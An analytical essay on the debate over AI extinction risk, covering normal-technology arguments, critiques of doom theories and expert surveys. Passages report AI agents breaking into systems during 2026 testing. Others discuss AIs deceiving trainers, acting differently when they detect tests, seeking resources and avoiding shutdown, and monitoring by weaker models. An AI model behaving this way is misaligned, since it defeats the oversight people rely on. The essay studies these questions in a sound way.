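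Slow adoption wouldn't by itself stop a hostile superintelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also needs a claim about power. They describe the feared sequence as two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step will happen and try to make sure a powerful AI has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent the first step by limiting what even a very capable system can reach and do.

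Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come largely from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its current task requires. Circuit breakers should stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and people should be able to reverse its actions. Simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want such controls anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. But they admit that market pressure failed with social media, where it is much harder to trace harm back to a product. They also leave out military AI, although that is where an AI might most directly acquire the means to kill.

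Patel (2026) distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, joking that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. Stalin's power came from his office and from the people who obeyed its holder. But the example can also support the other side, because Stalin wasn't born into that office. He outmanoeuvred cleverer rivals to get it, and institutions can limit power only while the people inside them stop the wrong candidate from taking office.

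Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on persuasion having limits. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by experiments in which a model changes someone's opinion, or gets them to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where they think good human teams have nearly reached the limit set by chance.

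The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their *Guide* that they are comparing AI with trained people who have tools, not with unaided human brains. Better AI can improve those tools. The clarification is fair, but it makes the prediction less useful, because the more AI the human team uses, the less its success shows that people could restrain a system they had come to rely on.

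A stronger reply is that the danger could begin inside AI companies, before a model is deployed. The *Guide* says that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet the 2026 break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and by Claude models happened during companies' own work and testing. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a developer can use its newest model the day it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere limits how much of the economy such a model could disrupt at first, but offers less protection if the model can hack into systems it wasn't given access to. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and calls technical progress on alignment urgent.

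### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

The two researchers have kept their main claim as AI has improved quickly. They say a breakthrough shouldn't count against it, nor a disappointing model in its favour. They have also tried to measure what capability scores leave out. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported on a paper they co-wrote, which recommends measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably is hard to trust with important work, which would slow adoption.

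Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, has become more cautious. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened. They argued that the limits on AI's power were mostly outside the system, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it.

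The qualification matters because a sudden change of this kind is one of the things halt advocates fear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says self-improvement isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. It also reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code isn't the same as better research, and the figure comes from a company that sells the tool. But it does describe rapid adoption in the one industry where that could produce such a change.

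In October Narayanan defended the argument about power on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The next month he and Kapoor helped found a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects for recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced the organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They treat alignment as one of several defences and want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had given alignment only a very limited role. Someone who builds safeguards could agree with most of the new programme and still think extinction much more likely than its founders do.

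### Can anything we see now refute the theory?

Narayanan and Kapoor named some predictions that could fail, but Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have not. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, takes its title from this complaint, which is broader than their objections to the analogy between evolution and AI training. They ask for a theory of training that also predicts something about the models people can already test. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

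Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, often after developers have given it new tools. Barnett and colleagues argue that if training produces alien aims, someone should have caught these systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before language models, did not foresee the models or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, and that once the evidence appeared, the two said their theory had always allowed for it.

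Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's method is mistaken, and they compare it to theology because it often starts from parables instead of observations. Belief in a flat Earth is also mistaken, they argue, but it starts from something people observe. In one parable, meant to show that gradual progress wouldn't help, people enslave unfriendly dragons, who will roast their masters once fully grown whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that since there are no dragons, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

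Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related complaint that p(doom) can't be calculated from records, as a death rate can. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone could repeat his sums. There are no such records for extinction by AI, which is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones.

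Defenders of the theory answer that a danger can be deduced from what is already known. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Barnett and colleagues, points out that a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, even if current models can't carry out the plan. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. When researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics tend to dismiss the setting as artificial.

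That reply explains why evidence might be missing, but Barnett and colleagues object to theories that can always explain missing evidence. It is better to test separately the argument's premises, each of which implies something about systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

| Premise | What it predicts about weaker systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reliably determine a system's goals | Good behaviour often breaks down in unfamiliar situations | Training on a few situations keeps working in very different ones as models improve |
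| Most aims give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown | More capable agents do this more often on long tasks, unless developers train them not to | More capable agents with the same opportunities do it less, without special training |
| Safe tests can't show how a system would behave when it could win | Models behave differently once they can tell a test from real use | Behaviour stays the same whether or not a model can tell |

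Researchers can check all three, and the break-ins of 2026 are relevant to the second. But a successful prediction favours the extinction theory only if rival theories predicted something else. Barnett and colleagues also expected models to cheat on tasks, so a cheating model does little to show whether they or Yudkowsky are right. An AI that pursued one hidden aim across many unrelated tasks would be much better evidence for the extinction theory, because Barnett and colleagues wouldn't expect it.

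No experiment on a weak system can show for certain what a system able to defeat humanity would do. Barnett and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems as AI grows more powerful, and nobody can test that in advance for the most powerful systems either. The charge of unfalsifiability is a strong objection to near-certainty that everyone will die, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

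The essay's point about human-like misbehaviour is even less reassuring. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to people. Another commenter replied that even a single superintelligent human would be dangerous, because that person would want things other people don't.

### Designing AI to stay controllable

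Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has long rejected their level of alarm. He thinks engineers can design controllable AI systems and gradually make them safer as they improve them. On this view, humanity does not have to solve alignment all at once, just as engineers did not solve aircraft safety all at once.

Barnett and colleagues offer some evidence for this approach. OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a grand solution to alignment. The company released models, saw what went wrong and corrected it in the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect the same process to work for more powerful systems.

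Models have become better at following instructions, but that isn't quite the same as being controllable. A more capable model is better at inferring what its users want, which makes it more helpful but would also make it better at hiding a fault. Developers can correct faults gradually only if they can see them. LeCun's approach also requires every developer who could build a dangerous system to choose a controllable design, even those who could get ahead with a different one.

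Some sceptics argue that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, unwise or malicious, so reducing those failings would remove the danger without any need to study takeovers by a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues, who call this the argument from human frailty, reply that researchers may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. They add that if every possible disaster counts as human frailty because someone made a bad decision, the premise is true but gives no guidance. They also observe that LeCun and Hinton judge the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. That makes it hard to rely on experts to agree in time that a particular system is no longer controllable.

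## What surveys of experts show

Several groups have tried to find out what people in the field other than LeCun and Hinton believe. The averages they have published range from 0.38% to 34%, but most of these are not estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone, so they should not be compared as if they were.

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction. The figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. A year earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought subject experts together with superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in scored tournaments.

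More recent figures come from three groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of a standing expert panel.

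| Who answered | Date | Sample | Outcome | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 169 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this version | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
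| AI risk specialists in the Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | September to November 2025 | 272, with 34 to 163 rating each risk | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, and for 5 of 24 with mitigation |
| Safety leaders attending the summit | February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
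| AI experts on the standing panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | Not stated in the published summary | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Only the tournament's figures are for extinction alone. AI Impacts and the summit's organisers both counted disempowerment as well, and the organisers' question didn't mention AI. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. One safety leader put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another was thinking mostly of indirect effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

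The panel's estimates depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates are 0.08% and 1%. Combining the two scenarios into a single estimate would also require judging how likely each one is.

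### Why the same answers give both 5% and 16%

Suppose five researchers give answers of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64%. The median is the middle answer when they are in order, which is 5%. The mean is their total, 80, divided by five, which is 16%. If the most worried researcher had said 14% instead of 64%, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would stay at 5%.

The answers to the AI Impacts survey were skewed in the same way. At least half of the respondents said 5% or less, but enough gave very high figures to raise the mean to 16.2%. The summit's 59 answers ran from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more, so the mean there is also well above the median.

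The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. But a reader who can't tell which researcher is right, and gives each an equal chance, should end up with the mean. Neither is a consensus, since nobody in the example believes the mean of 16% and only one person believes the median of 5%. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can make experts sound calm or frightened by choosing which one to quote.

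### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. The version in the table asked how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The second version added a 100-year limit, and the median was again 5%. The third, which 661 people answered, asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

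These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. The groups were random, so it's unlikely that one contained more worried people, and the same thing had happened in 2022. A few words doubled the median, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

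The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why the forecasts for two such similar events are about 70 years apart.

The rest of the survey makes it hard to sort researchers into optimists and pessimists. About 68% thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Other dangers worried more people. 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had at the time. They were split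 on what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current pace.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, and it doesn't seem to have published them since. The best-known figure in this debate therefore dates from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

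### The dispute over wording and selection

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline, and he would rather fund careful analysis of each risk than collect guesses.

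Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what the imagined AI could do. Margaret Mitchell ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that the people who do answer are more junior or keener to be heard. She also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

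Dietterich's objection about the assumption of very advanced AI applies to only part of the survey. AI Impacts told people to make that assumption when it asked about the long-run effects on humanity, but not in the three extinction questions. Both kinds of question produced a median of about 5%, so the assumption can't explain the figure. His wider complaint is harder to answer, because asking for the probability of extinction implies that it is worth estimating.

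In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replied mainly to the charge that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%.

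That last result is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the 5%. It also makes the figure weaker as expert judgement, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. But Grace can fairly reply that researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

The response rate leaves more room for doubt. About 15% of the invited researchers answered, which Grace considers normal for such a large survey, and she is probably right. She compared respondents with non-respondents on some demographic details. Women were less likely to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to take part, but tended to see more risk, so these differences partly cancel out. Nobody can compare the two groups' opinions about AI, because the non-respondents' opinions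 are unknown.

People may also have trouble expressing very small probabilities. Grace discusses an earlier experiment in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered a standard question. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would mean almost nothing. Grace doubts that they would, because someone who believes the risk is tiny can enter 0 or 1. She also notes that only one experiment has found the effect. But its participants were college graduates, not people unfamiliar with numbers, and repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be more convincing than either side's guess.

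Selection affects results more when people choose to take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band. The changed wording and more than two years of AI progress may have raised these figures, but people who expect no danger also seldom attend such events.

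The same applies to the safety leaders, whose careers are devoted to preventing the outcome they were estimating. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, asked them to read one another's memos, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the people invited leaned towards one school of thought but doubted that the memos had much influence. Even within this group, half of the answers were below 25%.

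### What researchers name when they choose the danger

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), by a team at University College London, analysed 4,260 researchers' answers to a survey from the summer of 2024. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words rather than give probabilities. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

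The team had criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They think asking researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team's own results offer some support for this, since no single worry dominated and 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

But the 3.4% is compatible with the 5%, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation, which is already happening. The team also counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories.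 That is about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A question about one worry is not enough to support that conclusion. About half of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with seeing AI as a normal technology. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry, but only 5% of them did.

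Participation was lower than in the AI Impacts survey. The London team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 finished it and gave consent to be in the analysis. The team reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace put it at 4%, which counts only those in the analysis. The team also paid nobody, which gave it less protection against self-selection. It acknowledges that people who like answering questions about AI's effects on society may not be typical researchers. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), presents the full results.

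### What the Delphi study measured

The Delphi study is the most detailed attempt to compare different dangers of AI, and its figures are the easiest to misread. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, including researchers, policy advisers and risk specialists. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

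The first round took place in September 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that ranged from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. For each risk, they split 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks. In October the researchers showed everyone the combined ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and participants could change their answers. A third round followed in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

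The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as usual. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, then concentration of power at 18.0% and competition between developers or states at 16.6%.

Mitigation lowered the figures for every risk, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks were each at 12%. The concentration of power was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. Misaligned AI, the danger at the centre of the extinction argument, fell by about 8 points to 9%.

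None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused at least about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000, and the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher. A wave of cybercrime could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues had originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year.

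The figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent. If they were, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

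The percentages are also means, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so a few very high answers may have raised the average, as in the example of the five researchers. The closest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15%. The Delphi experts gave several individual risks a higher probability than that, over a slightly shorter period and with a far higher threshold for deaths. Part of the gap probably comes from the Delphi study's use of means and its wider definition of harm, which included damage to rights and democracy, and part may come from who the experts were.

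Saeri and colleagues recruited some experts through colleagues' recommendations and a public self-nomination form, and they acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Having experts rate only familiar subjects could have had a similar effect, since people tend to specialise in dangers that concern them. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, the order differed from the severity ranking. Unsafe overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

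Safeguard builders could cite the drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities as a sign that ordinary precautions work, while halt advocates could cite the 12% that remains. The results offer little further support to either side. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined a different set, and they didn't ask what a halt would achieve.

### Opinion and risk

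The surveys show that many people who work on AI take extinction seriously, but most do not expect it. Showing that they take it seriously is one of Grace's main reasons for asking. In 2023 a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but only about one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. The figure of over 90% from MIRI's research leaders is therefore far outside the usual range, even among safety leaders.

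Superforecasters are less worried than experts about some AI risks, but not all of them. In the 2022 tournament, their figure for extinction was about an eighth of the experts', a gap that researchers later tried to explain in a follow-up. But on the panel's question about an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, the median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to cause serious accidents or attacks, though in 2022 they doubted that it would kill everyone.

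Surveys of experts don't establish how likely extinction is. A large sample averages out random errors but not a mistake that most respondents share, and AI researchers may share mistakes because they read the same papers and work with the same systems. If nearly all of them underestimate how fast AI will improve, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

Experts have underestimated AI progress before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's own forecasts suggest that this error matters, because they put the risk of catastrophe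 much higher if progress was rapid. The error doesn't show that estimates of extinction are too low, though, because faster progress might also bring better defences.

Researchers can report their own wishes accurately, and those wishes may be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap does not measure how many researchers changed their minds.

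## Why experts differ on the probability of catastrophe

Surveys show how far apart experts' estimates are, but not why they differ. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may expect slower progress than someone who puts it at 25%, may think AI will be easier to control, or may never have read the case for worry. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations in three studies. In one, they had two opposing groups argue for eight weeks. In another, they asked AI experts what kind of thing they think AI is, and in the third, they analyzed the reasoning in hundreds of podcast interviews.

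### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than experts did, and neither side persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly absorbed the experts' arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

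The study recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. In the tournament, all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, the first of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The sceptics read the case for worry and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

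Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under the rule of machines.

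| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups hardly narrowed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains only part of this change, since three of the six attributed theirs to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either, because the groups also disagreed under a looser one. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned participants.

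The two sides also mostly understood each other. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the arguments people listed for their opponents mostly matched the ones the opponents gave themselves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary spotted an important exception. The concerned participants' list of their own arguments began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they listed the concerned side's arguments.

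Sceptics and people who are concerned about extinction both multiply probabilities, but they start from opposite assumptions. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong for everyone to die, whereas concerned people ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding. If extinction requires all five, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If survival requires all five, the probability of survival is about 33%, so the probability of extinction is about 67%.

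The groups also trust different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tend to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrust arguments with many steps. Concerned participants think past technologies are a poor guide to something as new as AI. They would rather look at the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

Readers of the summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that people who expect a break with history need a longer argument, because the other side can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but thought that a long argument that can't persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record probably isn't good enough. The failure to persuade counts against the argument for extinction, but only as far as superforecasters are good judges of this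 question. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that were open for two years or less. The concerned group's confidence is no better supported, since the organisers chose its members because they were already worried.

### How a crux changes the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. To measure a crux, a researcher needs to know how likely each person thinks the event is and what that person would believe if it happened. The rest follows from a rule of consistency. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

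estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

A sceptic might put the risk at 1%, give some event a 10% chance, and expect to move to 5% if it happened. That possibility contributes 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5 percentage points, to the 1%. The other 0.5 points must come from the 90% chance that the event doesn't happen, so the sceptic's estimate in that case has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56%. A concerned person at 25% might give the same event a 50% chance, and expect to move to 35% if it happened or 15% if it didn't.

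| | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| Concerned person | 50% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Gap | | 24 points | 30 points | About 14 points |

The event would alarm both of them but widen the gap between their estimates, because the concerned person's would rise by ten percentage points and the sceptic's by only four. The gap would narrow if the event never happened. The ratio between their estimates would change in the opposite direction. The concerned person's estimate is now 25 times the sceptic's, and it would be only 7 times as high after the event but about 27 times as high without it. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for their main measures because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%.

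Both people should expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. The sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and so expects a gap of 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 14.4, or about 16 points. The concerned person expects about 22. Combining their odds with a geometric mean, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, gives the event a 25% chance and an expected gap of about 18 points. Learning whether the event happens would therefore remove roughly a quarter of the disagreement on average.

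No real question did nearly as well for a typical pair of opponents. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. A sceptic with the alias Blake gave this a 15% chance, and a concerned participant called Yael gave it 31.5%. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change that estimate either way. Yael put it at 22.9% and would raise it to 30.5% after a yes or lower it to 19.4% after a no. A yes would therefore widen their gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Since both think a no is more likely, they should expect to end up about one point closer, roughly 5% of their disagreement.

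Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely must also think it unlikely that new evidence will raise their estimate many times over. If they put the probability at 0.1%, they can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of a discovery that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics who rarely change their minds may therefore be reasoning consistently, though they may also be stubborn.

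### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each side, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this wouldn't affect the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than planning to defer to the people they trusted. Even so, each side evidently expected its own experts to recognise good evidence and doubted that the other side's would.

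Their other cruxes hardly overlapped. Concerned participants wanted to know whether researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment, or whether major powers would go to war. Sceptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone would exist, and whether an AI would swing an election on its own initiative. Some popular topics were not cruxes for either side. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate of the risk at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government made companies test models before release.

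Participants disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean for the risk of extinction. If the world economy grew by at least 15% in a single year by 2070, ten said they would be more worried about extinction, eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful the AI had become.

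These answers are not very stable. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, lower than the estimate they had started with. Several concerned participants had also said that particular policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet three of them changed their estimates during the study because of attention from policymakers. People may be bad at predicting what will change their minds.

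### The gap over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or people's average rating of their lives falling below four out of ten.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
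|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
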